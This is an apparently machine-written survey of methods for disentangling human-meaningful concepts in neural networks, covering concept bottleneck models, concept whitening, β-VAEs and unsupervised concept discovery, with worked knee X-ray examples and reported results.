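# Disentangling human-meaningful concepts in neural networks: benefits, labelling costs and the problem of scoring discovered concepts

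## What it means to disentangle concepts in a neural network

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples to turn an input, such as an X-ray, into an output, such as a grade of arthritis. In between, it computes many internal numbers. Disentangling concepts means arranging those numbers so that each concept has its own unit or direction, which carries only that concept. A concept here is a property that people can name and recognise in an input, such as "bone spur" in an X-ray or "legal language" in a document. Ordinary training usually spreads the information about each concept over many units and mixes it with information about others. Researchers try to separate the concepts so that people can see what a network has learned, change it, and find out what effect the change has. They disagree about how to do this and how much separation is worthwhile.

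### Layers, activations and directions

The smallest part of a network is a unit, also called a neuron. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that turns negative values into zero. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer passes its outputs to the next. Freiesleben (2023) explains in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that during training, an algorithm measures the error in the network's predictions and adjusts the weights in the direction that should reduce it. The training examples specify only what the last layer should output, so the middle layers can compute anything that helps produce it.

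A unit's activation is the number it produces for a given input. A layer of 500 units produces 500 activations, and this list of numbers, or vector, is the layer's representation of the input. The vector can be pictured as a point in a 500-dimensional space, called the latent space, with one axis for each unit. A direction in that space gives each unit a weight, and the weighted sum of a point's activations measures how far the point lies along that direction.

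A concept can correspond to a direction that does not lie along any single axis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) describes a well-known example from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". The space seems to have a direction for gender, although no single axis represents it. It is uncertain how widely concepts are represented this way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, treats the idea that concepts are directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and lists counterexamples.

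### Entangled units and superposition

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) studied a network trained on 2.4 million photographs to distinguish 205 kinds of scene. They showed online workers the 60 images that activated each unit most strongly, and asked them to name the common theme and mark the images that did not fit. For about 60% of the units in each layer, more than three quarters of the images fitted. Many units failed this test even though it was generous, since it used only the strongest activations.

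One unit from this work has become a standard illustration of entanglement. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reproduces the images that activate it, some of which show dining tables and others Greek-style buildings. The two are unrelated, and an observer cannot tell from a high activation which of them is in the photograph. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. Many units can also detect the same concept. Zhou and colleagues counted 15 units that detected buildings in a single layer of 256.

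One proposed cause of such a unit is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than the layer has dimensions, so the concepts have to share dimensions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a small network that had to store five features, their word for properties of the input, in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. But when each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

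When features share dimensions, one can cause a false reading of another. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31. If one feature is fully present and its neighbour is absent, a reading along the neighbour's direction gives 0.31 instead of 0. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. It does little harm as long as features are rare, because two neighbours then seldom occur together and the network can filter out small false readings. Larger layers have much more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

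Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and they cite work in which polysemantic units arose even though there were enough units for every feature. Superposition would explain the unit for tables and buildings, but that unit could have another cause.

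### What disentanglement demands

Rudin and colleagues write the goal as a constraint on a concept *c* and the neuron meant to hold it:

Signal(*c*, neuron) = Signal(*c*, layer)

The left side is the signal about the concept that passes through the one neuron, and the right side is the signal that passes through the whole layer. In their reading, all the signal about the concept must pass through that neuron and no other. For example, if a layer has a neuron for lamps and someone hid that neuron's output, nobody should be able to tell from the rest of the layer whether the picture contains a lamp. If every neuron satisfies the constraint for its own concept, each axis of the latent space represents one concept.

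This is a strong demand, and people often take weaker findings for it. Four properties need keeping apart:

- The concept is decodable from the layer: some calculation on the activations recovers it.
- A unit is aligned with the concept: the activation of that unit alone is enough to tell whether the concept is present.
- The unit is pure: it carries nothing besides the concept.
- The network uses the unit: a change in its activation changes the output.

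A toy network for knee X-rays shows how little we can conclude from decodability. Let *b* be 1 if the knee has a bone spur and 0 if not, and let *n* be 1 if the joint space is narrow and 0 if not. The layer has two units. Unit 1 computes *b* + *n*, unit 2 computes *b* − *n*, and the network outputs unit 1 minus unit 2 as its grade.

| Bone spur (*b*) | Narrow joint (*n*) | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Grade |
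|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Half the sum of the two units always equals *b*, so the bone spur is perfectly decodable, but neither unit is aligned with it. Unit 1 is 1 both for a knee with only a spur and for a knee with only a narrow joint. Unit 2 is 0 both for a healthy knee and for a knee with both findings. Neither unit is pure, because narrowing changes both. The network also does not use the spur, because a spur raises both units by 1 and the subtraction cancels it.

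A unit can also align with one concept while encoding another and having no effect on the output. For example, if unit 1 computes 2*b* + *n*, unit 2 computes *n*, and the grade depends only on unit 2, then unit 1 detects spurs perfectly, since its value is 0 or 1 without a spur and 2 or 3 with one. But its value is odd exactly when the joint is narrow, so it also encodes narrowing, and it does not affect the grade.

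Real systems can come close to this. Radiologists grade arthritis of the knee on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4 and is based on narrowing of the joint space, bone spurs and hardening of the bone under the cartilage. Irfan, Khatim and colleagues (2026), in *Knee-xRAI*, built a system that turns these findings into 50 numbers and passes them, together with the image, to a network that outputs the grade. When they set the joint-space numbers to zero, the network went from recognising 88% of grade 4 knees to recognising none. When they erased or shuffled the ten bone-spur numbers, the system's agreement with the true grades, 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect, changed by less than 0.01. This is weaker evidence about bone spurs themselves, because the network may have detected them in the image and the spur measurements were rough.

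Freiesleben therefore counts a part of a network as representing a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and if removing or altering it disturbs the role that the concept plays in the prediction. By this standard, Freiesleben considers the evidence that single units represent human concepts very weak. In one much-studied image network, researchers matched up to 37 units to "airplane", and removing concept units typically reduced performance on the class concerned by only around 8%. However, Barez and colleagues point out that unchanged performance after a removal does not prove that the network ignored the information, since it may have used a copy elsewhere.

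The vocabulary adds to the confusion because researchers use "disentanglement" both for one of three common measures and for all three together. *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (2021) defines these measures, which score representations against known concepts. Informativeness is how much the representation captures about the concepts, completeness is the degree to which a single unit captures each concept, and disentanglement is the degree to which each unit captures at most one concept. These correspond closely to decodability, alignment and purity, respectively. None of the three tests whether the network uses the concepts it represents.

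### Probes and mutual information

Researchers usually test decodability with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict one labelled concept from a network's activations. For example, a researcher runs X-rays that radiologists have marked for bone spurs through the finished network, records the activations of one layer, and trains the probe to predict the marks, leaving the network unchanged. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations, so training it amounts to finding a direction for the concept. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained linear probes on an ordinary network that graded knee X-rays. The probes' predictions of ten clinical concepts had an average correlation of 0.72 with the radiologists' assessments, so the activations partly encoded the concepts, although nobody had trained the network on them.

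Behind the probe stands a quantity from information theory. The mutual information between a concept *c* and a representation *h* is

I(*c*; *h*) = H(*c*) − H(*c* | *h*)

where H(*c*) is the uncertainty about the concept before one sees the activations and H(*c* | *h*) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards, both in bits. Suppose that in the first toy network half the knees have a spur and half, independently, have a narrow joint. The uncertainty about the spur is then 1 bit. Both units together remove all of it. Unit 1 alone settles the matter when it reads 0 or 2, which is half the time, and otherwise leaves even odds, so it carries half a bit. The same holds for unit 2.

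*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes training a probe as a way to estimate this quantity. The estimate depends on the probe, because a simple one may miss information that is present in a complicated form, while a powerful one may memorise its training examples. To detect memorising, researchers train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much better the real one does. Even a probe that passes this test doesn't show whether the network uses the information. Belinkov reports an experiment in which every example used to train the model had the same value of some linguistic property. The property could not help with the task, but probes still learned to predict it from the trained model.

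Mutual information also makes the constraint of Rudin and colleagues more exact, since they leave the meaning of "signal" open. If signal means mutual information, the first toy network breaks the constraint, because half a bit is less than one. The second satisfies it for both concepts, since unit 1 carries the full bit about the spur and unit 2 the full bit about the joint. Yet unit 1 still carries information about the narrowing. Read as an equation between amounts of information, then, the constraint guarantees alignment but not purity. The word "only" in the verbal version is needed to require purity as well. Purity is harder to judge when concepts occur together in the data, as medical findings often do. A clean spur unit will then carry some information about the joint space, because the presence of a spur does. The unit is impure only if it leaks, meaning that it carries information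 beyond what the concept itself provides.

### What people hope to gain

Koh and colleagues' knee X-ray setting shows the four benefits that people hope for:

- Monitoring: a radiologist reads off which findings the network has registered, such as a bone spur or a narrow joint space.
- Intervention: she changes the value of one finding by hand, and the network recomputes the grade.
- Counterfactual reasoning: she asks whether the network would still have graded the arthritis as severe if the joint space had been normal.
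- Correction of errors: she sees that the supposed spur is an artefact of the image, removes it, and gets a better grade.

Of these benefits, monitoring requires only decodability, if the aim is just to know what information is present. The other three involve changing a concept, so they require that the network uses the concept and that changing it leaves other concepts unchanged. Koh and colleagues note that even when a probe predicts a concept well from a combination of neurons, it is unclear how to alter the activations to change that concept alone. They add that an intervention changes a value inside the model, not in the patient. It therefore shows how the predicted grade depends on the predicted spur, which may differ from how the disease depends on spurs.

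### Four positions

Researchers take four main positions on how to obtain these benefits. Some train networks on concepts that people have labelled, typically using a concept bottleneck model, which predicts the named concepts and then computes its answer from those predictions. Others discover concepts without labels and name them afterwards. The best-known tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, which learns to express activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, describe a trade-off between the control that labels give people over the concepts, which takes enormous effort, and the easy scaling of learning without labels, which leaves people to work out what the concepts mean. A third group hopes to ease this trade-off by having AI models write the labels. A fourth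 doubts that full separation is needed and would read from the network only what a particular task requires. Barez and colleagues list a "pragmatic" orientation like this alongside an "ambitious" one that aims at complete understanding.

All four depend on whether people who can see and edit concepts monitor models better and catch more mistakes. Those who want to edit concepts also need to know whether one can change while the others stay fixed, and whether keeping each concept to its own meaning is worth the loss of accuracy. The case for labels depends on their price and quality, whoever writes them. The case for discovery faces a more basic doubt, because unlabelled data may not single out the human concepts at all. Where no labels exist to check against, it is also unclear how anyone could score the concepts a method finds.

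## The case for training with human-labelled concepts

Nobody decides what a unit in an ordinary network stands for, so people have to work it out after training, and they often find mixtures, such as the unit that responds to both dining tables and Greek-style buildings. Supporters of labelled concepts would choose the meaning before training. If radiologists have marked thousands of X-rays for bone spurs, and training ties one unit to those marks, a user can read that unit as "bone spur". The user can also check the unit's output against a radiologist's judgement on new X-rays and correct it when it is wrong.

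Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, add that searching a finished network for a concept works only if examples of that concept happen to lie together in a part of the latent space that a simple classifier can pick out. Ordinary training does nothing to bring this about. Rudin and colleagues think this matters most where mistakes have serious consequences, because a network can give right answers for a wrong reason during training and then fail in practice. They do not promise that readable concepts will make people trust a network, and a radiologist who sees that the network has mistaken an artefact for a spur has good reason to reject its grade.

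### The concept bottleneck model

Koh and colleagues revived an older design that had fallen behind ordinary networks in accuracy. They take an ordinary network and resize one of its layers so that it has exactly one unit per concept. The part before this layer, *g*, turns the input *x* into predicted concepts *ĉ*, and the part after it, *f*, turns the predicted concepts into an answer *ŷ*:

*x* → *ĉ* = *g*(*x*) → *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*)

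The layer is a bottleneck because *f* receives only the predicted concepts. Each training example needs an input, its concept labels and the right answer. After training, the network predicts the concepts without labels.

Training has to reduce two kinds of error. The task loss measures how far the answer is from the right one, and the concept loss measures how far each predicted concept is from its label. A weight λ sets their relative importance:

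total loss = task loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses)

Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts:

- **Independent:** *g* learns to predict the concepts from the images, while *f* separately learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels.
- **Sequential:** *g* learns first, and *f* then learns from the predictions of *g*, including its mistakes.
- **Joint:** both parts learn at once from the total loss, so errors in the answer also shape the concepts.

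Joint training produces an ordinary network when λ is close to 0 and approaches sequential training when λ is very large. The choice of scheme also affects how well the model responds to corrections. In independent training, *f* learns from true concept values, which a person also supplies when correcting a mistake. In the other two schemes, it learns from predicted values, which have a different distribution. On knee X-rays, the independent model was accordingly the most accurate once all the concepts had been corrected, but slightly less accurate than the others when none had been.

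Two simpler designs give people less control. In the first, a network predicts concepts as an extra output beside its answer. The answer does not depend on these predictions, so editing them does not change it. In the second, the network computes its answer from both the predicted concepts and the image itself. Editing a concept then has some effect, but information about that concept may still reach the answer directly from the image.

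The bottleneck closes that path, and the concept loss aligns each unit with its concept. However, nothing in the design keeps a unit pure, and *f* may still ignore some of the concepts. Researchers therefore judge such models by three measures, described in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026): answer accuracy, concept accuracy, and intervenability, which is whether the answers improve as people supply more true concept values. Intervenability tests whether *f* uses the concepts properly.

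### A correction worked through

*Automatic Grading of Individual Knee Osteoarthritis Features in Plain Radiographs* includes an X-ray of a knee with grade 3 bone spurs in all four places where radiologists grade them. The joint space has grade 2 narrowing on the outer side and none on the inner side. The knee has an overall Kellgren–Lawrence grade of 3, which *Emergence of Deep Learning in Knee Osteoarthritis Diagnosis* describes as definite narrowing with multiple spurs. Koh and colleagues merged grades 0 and 1 and moved the others down by one, so the correct grade for this knee on their scale of 0 to 3 is 2.

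Suppose, for illustration, that *f* computes

grade = *s*/3 + *l*/2 + *m*/2

where *s* is the average spur grade, *l* the narrowing on the outer side and *m* the narrowing on the inner side. Suppose also that *g* largely misses the narrowing on the outer side.

| | *s* | *l* | *m* | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own prediction | 2.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Radiologist corrects *l* to 2 | 2.7 | 2 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
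| Radiologist asks about a normal joint space (*l* = 0) | 2.7 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The radiologist notices that the predicted value of 0.6 is too low for the narrowing she can see, and changes it to 2. Only *f* runs again, with the other predictions unchanged, and the grade rises from 1.3 to the correct 2.0. She can then test a counterfactual by setting the same value to 0. The model predicts 1.0, which corresponds to grade 2 on the original scale, the clinical grade for definite spurs without definite narrowing.

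A person can also use an intervention to tell the model something she already knows. In Espinosa Zarlenga's example, a radiologist tells the model that a bone spur is present before it processes the X-ray. This information would be very hard to express by altering pixels.

### Results on knees and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. The first used 36,369 observations of knees from 4,172 patients, with ten concepts covering spurs, narrowing and hardened bone in different parts of the joint. The second used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Because the bird labels were noisy, the researchers gave all photographs of a species the same labels, chosen by majority vote within that species.

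| Model | Knees: root mean square error, in grades | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the knee task, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential and joint models did slightly better than the ordinary network. On the bird task, every bottleneck model did worse than the ordinary network. A network that predicted the attributes only as an extra output had an error rate of 16.2%, lower than the ordinary network's. This suggests that the attribute labels were useful for training, and that requiring the bottleneck models to base their answers only on the attributes caused the drop in accuracy.

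The bottleneck models also predicted the concepts more accurately than linear probes applied to the ordinary network. On birds, they got 3% of the attributes wrong, compared with 9% for the probes. Training on the concepts therefore produced information that a linear probe could not recover from an ordinary network.

On knees, the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. Koh and colleagues analysed a simplified linear case to see when concepts should help in this way. Let *k* be the number of concepts, *d* the number of input values, σ²_C the noise in the concepts and σ²_Y the noise in the answers. The excess error of a model is its error above the unavoidable minimum. As the number of training examples grows, the analysis gives

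excess error of independent bottleneck ÷ excess error of ordinary model ≤ ((*k*/*d*)σ²_Y + σ²_C) ÷ (σ²_Y + σ²_C)

With 10 concepts, 1,000 input values, answer noise of 1 and concept noise of 0.1, the right side is 0.1, so the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the excess error. If the concept noise is 10, the right side is 0.91 and the guaranteed advantage nearly disappears. So concepts should help most when there are few of them and people can label them more reliably than the answer.

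To measure the value of corrections, the researchers replaced predicted concepts with their recorded true values, starting with the concepts whose correction had helped most on separate data. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3. Most of the recorded values came from a single radiologist, so the researchers took this as a hint that one radiologist working with the model could outperform either alone, but said that only studies with people could establish this.

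The gain may look larger in the knee data than it would be in a clinic. Radiologists had recorded spurs and hardening only for participants who reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit, and the researchers entered zeros for everyone else. The recorded values may therefore correlate more strongly with the grade than fresh readings would.

On birds, the researchers corrected related attributes together, so one query could answer every question about wing colour, for example. Accuracy again improved substantially, but only after several corrections, partly because they were made in random order. The researchers called the result optimistic, since it assumes that people never misidentify an attribute and that all birds of a species look alike. The effect of corrections also depends on how the model was trained. In a joint model with too small a λ, they slightly increased the error on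 the knee task.

Labelled concepts can also protect a network from misleading patterns in its training data. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own type of background, then changed which species went with which background for the test. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 62.7% of test images, and the bottleneck models in between 48.2% and 49.6%. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so each attribute appeared against many backgrounds in training, and the bottleneck models were less likely to associate it with any one of them.

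### What later models reach

Ordinary networks have improved a great deal on the bird task since these founding results. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary network with several kinds of bottleneck model, with and without a penalty on the amount of image information that the concept layer retains. The ordinary network was 91.9% accurate at identifying bird species and the best bottleneck model 77.8%, a gap of 14 percentage points, compared with 2.4 in Koh and colleagues' experiment. The two studies used different networks and training, so the wider gap does not mean that bottleneck models got worse. On a set of animal photographs, the ordinary network reached 89.3% and the best bottleneck model 88.6%. Bottleneck models now also work at a larger scale. Those in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*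 (2025) reach 77–80% on ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs, although an AI model wrote their concept labels.

Rudin and colleagues argue that there is no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The results for knees and animals support this view, but those for birds do not. They also argue that an interpretable model makes faults in the data easier to find and repair, which raises accuracy over the life of a project. That may be true, but a comparison on a fixed dataset cannot show it.

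The difference between tasks probably depends on how much of the answer the concepts contain. The knee concepts are the findings that define the arthritis grade, so the list is nearly complete. A concept set *C* is complete when the input *X* adds almost no information about the answer *Y* once we know the concepts, or I(*Y*; *X* | *C*) ≈ 0. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real concept sets are usually incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a task will need. A model without a concept for scales, for example, will struggle to recognise reptiles.

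The bird attributes seem to be far from complete. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers only on the attributes recorded for each photograph, and the best identified species with only 37.5% accuracy. Better labels might raise this figure, since a single crowdworker labelled each photograph. Still, a bottleneck model that reaches more than 70% may well be using information outside its named concepts, a problem called leakage.

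The same audit found that the species-wide bird labels agree with the labels for individual photographs only about 82% of the time. When they disagree, it is often because the labelled part is out of view. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model that matches the species-wide labels much more often than this must be inferring typical attributes from other signs of the species. The 97% that Koh and colleagues' models reached is therefore weak evidence that the "black wings" unit responds to the wings.

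### Concept whitening

Even a network that classifies every concept correctly can represent the concepts in overlapping ways. Chen and colleagues showed this by measuring the cosine similarity between the activations for different images, which is 1 when the activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. In an ordinary network, the similarity between images of different concepts was on average 0.94 times that between images of the same concept. In a network trained with an added concept loss that tied each concept to its own unit, the ratio fell only to 0.85.

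Their alternative, concept whitening, changes the geometry of a layer directly. It has two steps:

1. Whitening shifts the activations so that each unit has an average of zero, and rescales and mixes the units so that they all have the same spread and no two are correlated.
2. A rotation turns the axes so that examples of each labelled concept have the highest possible average activation along that concept's axis. All axes stay perpendicular.

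The rotation is possible because rotating whitened activations leaves them whitened. The first toy network for knee X-rays shows why it is needed. Its units compute *b* + *n* and *b* − *n* for a bone spur *b* and a narrow joint *n*. If each finding occurs independently in half the knees, the two units are already uncorrelated. Whitening turns them into √2(*b* + *n* − 1) and √2(*b* − *n*), which still mix the two findings. But knees with a spur now lie on average at the point (0.71, 0.71) and knees with a narrow joint at (0.71, −0.71). These directions are perpendicular, so the rotation can place an axis along each. The new activations are 2*b* − 1 and 2*n* − 1, each of which depends on only one finding.

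In a real network, the rotation stays fixed while the network learns its main task, and after every 20 batches of images the algorithm adjusts the rotation using the labelled concept examples. These examples can come from a separate dataset, so the main one doesn't need concept labels. The remaining axes have no assigned concept and can represent any other information the network uses.

This freedom helps preserve accuracy. Chen and colleagues inserted the module into four existing networks that classify scenes, assigned three object concepts in each run, and trained for one more pass through the data. Accuracy changed by between −0.6 and +0.2 percentage points. In a test with seven concepts, the similarity ratio was 0.35. The drawback is that, unlike in a bottleneck model, answers don't have to pass through the named concepts. To find out whether a concept matters, the researchers shuffle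 the values on its axis among the images and measure how much the error grows. Shuffling "airplane" made the network worse at recognising airfields but not bedrooms.

The method also shows how a concept develops from layer to layer. When the researchers whitened the second layer, the images that scored highest on the "airplane" axis mostly showed white or grey objects against blue, whatever the objects were. When they whitened the sixteenth layer, the highest-scoring images showed airplanes. A label specifies the concept people want an axis to represent, but an early layer may only be able to compute a rough substitute for it.

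Chen and colleagues concede that removing all correlation may be too strict, because concepts such as "airplane" and "sky" occur together. They suggest giving each general topic its own group of axes and allowing correlation within a group. Zero correlation is also a weaker condition than purity. If one unit takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and another computes its square, the two are uncorrelated, even though the second is zero exactly when the first is.

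### Difficulties that supporters admit

Rudin and colleagues, who favour this approach, list several unsolved problems. Whitening disentangles only the axes that have a concept assigned to them, so fully disentangling a layer of 500 units would require examples of 500 concepts, which would take a long time to load during training. Existing methods also disentangle only a single layer. Extending them to a whole network would require deciding which concepts belong in which layer, since early layers represent colours and textures and later ones represent objects. In their arthritis example, doctors might want the shape of the joint in an early layer and bone spurs in a later one, but current methods put both in the same layer. Rudin and colleagues consider it almost impossible to define such a hierarchy by hand for thousands of concepts.

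Another difficulty is that people tend to choose concepts for which labels already exist. For a study of skin lesions, Chen and colleagues chose "age under 20" and "size at least 10 mm" because the dataset included that information. Rudin and colleagues report that the available attributes may have lacked the key concept that the network used to recognise malignant lesions. Thresholds also discard information, since lesions of 10 mm and 30 mm get the same label. A concept that is natural for people may also not suit the task. For example, if a network needs only the light from a lamp, forcing it to recognise the whole lamp could reduce its accuracy.

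A longer list of concepts is more complete but gives the user more to check. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, rank the concepts so that an expert can check the most useful ones first. At each step they add the concept with the highest score, which is its mutual information with the answer minus its average mutual information with the concepts already chosen. They prove that the expected number of checks can grow with only the logarithm of the number of concepts, provided that experts rarely have to go far down the list. For that to hold when the groups to be checked double in size, as with 8, 16 and 32 concepts, the chance of needing each further group must halve. On birds the fitted chance fell by only about 4% per group, and at that rate their theorem has the expected number of checks growing almost in proportion to the number of concepts.

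Finally, being able to read the concepts does not show how the network combines them. For birds, Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer, which gives each attribute a visible weight for each species. For knees, they used a small three-layer network. A linear layer was about as accurate on knees before correction, but it improved less when they corrected the concepts, and they could not explain why. Rudin and colleagues suggest replacing this last step with a model that is flexible and readable, such as a neural version of a decision tree. Without one, a radiologist can still test the step by changing concepts and seeing how the grade changes, but ten concepts with four possible values each allow more than a million combinations.

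## The case for discovering concepts without labels

Training with concept labels requires someone to define the concepts first. Rudin and colleagues point to fields where nobody can. For example, a metamaterial is a solid built from a repeated cell of stiff and soft parts. Materials scientists want to predict whether a metamaterial has a band gap, a range of frequencies at which waves cannot travel through it. The answer depends on geometric patterns in the cell, most of which scientists have never defined and so cannot label. A network that gave each pattern its own unit would show which patterns are associated with a band gap, which could help people design new materials.

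People could name most of what an ordinary photograph of a bedroom contains, but the list would be very long, and datasets record only what some task required. They usually label the objects but not the lighting or the style of the furniture. Similarly, radiologists know many concepts that have few labels in the available datasets.

A fixed list of concepts also cannot reveal ones that nobody expected. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, ask how anyone could know in advance which concepts a finished network has learned. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, write that concepts proposed by people may reflect confirmation bias. In a network that recognises animals, they found a concept whose closest image patches showed grass. It mattered for recognising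 squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, but a list of animal body parts would have missed it.

### Generative models that separate independent factors

A variational autoencoder learns to compress images and rebuild them. Its encoder turns an image *x* into a short vector *z* of latent factors, giving each factor a mean and a spread from which the network draws a value. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the image from *z*. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, added a weight β to the quantity that training maximises:

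objective = E[log *p*(*x* | *z*)] − β × KL(*q*(*z* | *x*) ‖ *p*(*z*))

The first term is high when the decoder rebuilds the image well. The second is a penalty in which KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution for this image, *q*, is from a fixed distribution *p* in which all factors vary independently around zero. A factor that ignores the image can match *p* exactly and add no penalty, and the penalty rises as the factor carries more information. Setting β to 1 gives the ordinary variational autoencoder. Higgins and colleagues used 5 for pictures of chairs and 250 for photographs of celebrities.

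Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, showed why a larger β favours independent factors. Averaged over all images, the penalty splits into three parts:

average KL = I(*z*; *x*) + TC(*z*) + Σ KL(*q*(*z*ⱼ) ‖ *p*(*z*ⱼ))

The first part is the information that the factors carry about the image. The middle part, the total correlation, measures how much the factors depend on one another. For discrete factors, it is the sum of their separate uncertainties minus their joint uncertainty, and it is zero only when they are independent. The last part keeps each factor close to its prescribed distribution.

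In the toy network for knee X-rays, the two units compute *b* + *n* and *b* − *n*, where the bone spur *b* and the narrow joint *n* each occur in half the knees, independently of each other. Each unit has an uncertainty of 1.5 bits and the pair has 2 bits, so the total correlation is 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 1 bit. If one unit held *b* and the other *n*, the total correlation would be 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Both arrangements contain the same information about the knee, but this part of the penalty is lower for the one that separates the findings.

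A large β also penalises information about the image, so the rebuilt images lose fine detail. *A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE* (2019) proves that raising β worsens reconstruction as it makes the factors more independent. Because of this trade-off, Chen, Li and their co-authors increased only the weight on the total correlation, which gave a better balance between reconstruction and independence.

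Researchers find out what a factor means by varying it while holding the others fixed and looking at the images the decoder produces. In images of chairs, Higgins and colleagues found one factor for seat width and another for leg style, neither of which anyone had labelled. The ordinary autoencoder mixed width with leg style and viewing angle. In celebrity photographs, their model separated face direction, emotion and hairstyle.

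These successes depend on simple images. Rudin and colleagues report that such models work for faces or single objects but cannot yet break a scene into groups of objects. One likely reason is that real concepts are not independent, since beds and lamps tend to appear together. Independence is also not enough to identify human concepts. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that other methods readily produce independent components that match no human concept, and a later theorem shows that unlabelled data alone cannot determine which components are right. Even choosing β requires people to supply a few labels or inspect the images.

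### Classifiers that learn their own concepts

Labels for the task itself can give some guidance. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, built a classifier in which one part computes a small number of concept values, *h*, and another computes how relevant each concept is to the present input, θ. In its simplest form, the score for an answer is the sum of the products:

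*f*(*x*) = θ₁(*x*)*h*₁(*x*) + … + θₖ(*x*)*h*ₖ(*x*)

If θ were constant, this would be a plain weighted sum. Letting θ vary with the input makes the model much more powerful, but without a constraint it would be no easier to understand than any other network. The training loss therefore has two additions:

total loss = task loss + λ × stability loss + ξ × reconstruction loss

The stability loss compares how the answer responds to a small change in the input with how it would respond if the relevance scores stayed fixed. Keeping it low means similar inputs get similar explanations. The reconstruction loss ensures that the concepts retain enough information to rebuild the input, and a sparsity requirement keeps them from overlapping too much. On handwritten digits, one learned concept seemed to represent diagonal strokes, which are common in sevens, and another seemed to represent stylised twos.

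Yeh and colleagues instead leave a trained network unchanged and search one of its layers for a complete set of concepts. Each concept is a direction. They measure how far the activations for each part of the input lie along every direction, set low values to zero, and train a small network to rebuild the layer's activations from these scores. The rest of the original network then computes its answer from the rebuilt activations, which gives a measure of what the concepts preserve:

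completeness = (accuracy with concepts − accuracy of guessing) ÷ (original accuracy − accuracy of guessing)

The search favours directions that preserve the right answers, rewards each direction for lying close to its nearest examples, and penalises directions that resemble one another. Completeness is a property of the whole set of directions. For example, if the answer is whether an odd number of independent, evenly balanced concepts are present, leaving out one concept reduces completeness from 1 to 0.

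The researchers tested the method on artificial images containing up to 15 kinds of shape, of which only five determined the labels. People who looked at the examples closest to each discovered concept identified all five shapes, compared with an average of between 2.75 and 3.9 for four competing methods. On film reviews, a network with 90% accuracy needed only four concepts for a completeness of 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89% if guessing gives 50%. Two of these concepts grouped negative phrases such as "wasting my time" and the other two grouped mostly positive ones, so they were close to the negative and positive labels the network had to predict.

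De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, combine reconstruction and classification in what they call a learnable concept-based model. With *c* for the concepts and *y* for the class, training maximises

E[log *p*(*x* | *c*)] + E[log *p*(*y* | *c*)] − KL(*q*(*c* | *x*) ‖ *p*(*c*))

The first term rewards reconstructing the image, and the second rewards predicting the right class. The third pushes each concept towards being present in a set share of images, such as 20%. This term applies to the average over a batch, so the model can still predict with confidence that a concept is present in one image and absent from another. Each concept also has an embedding, a vector that adds detail. The embedding for a vehicle concept, for example, might encode the vehicle's colour and size.

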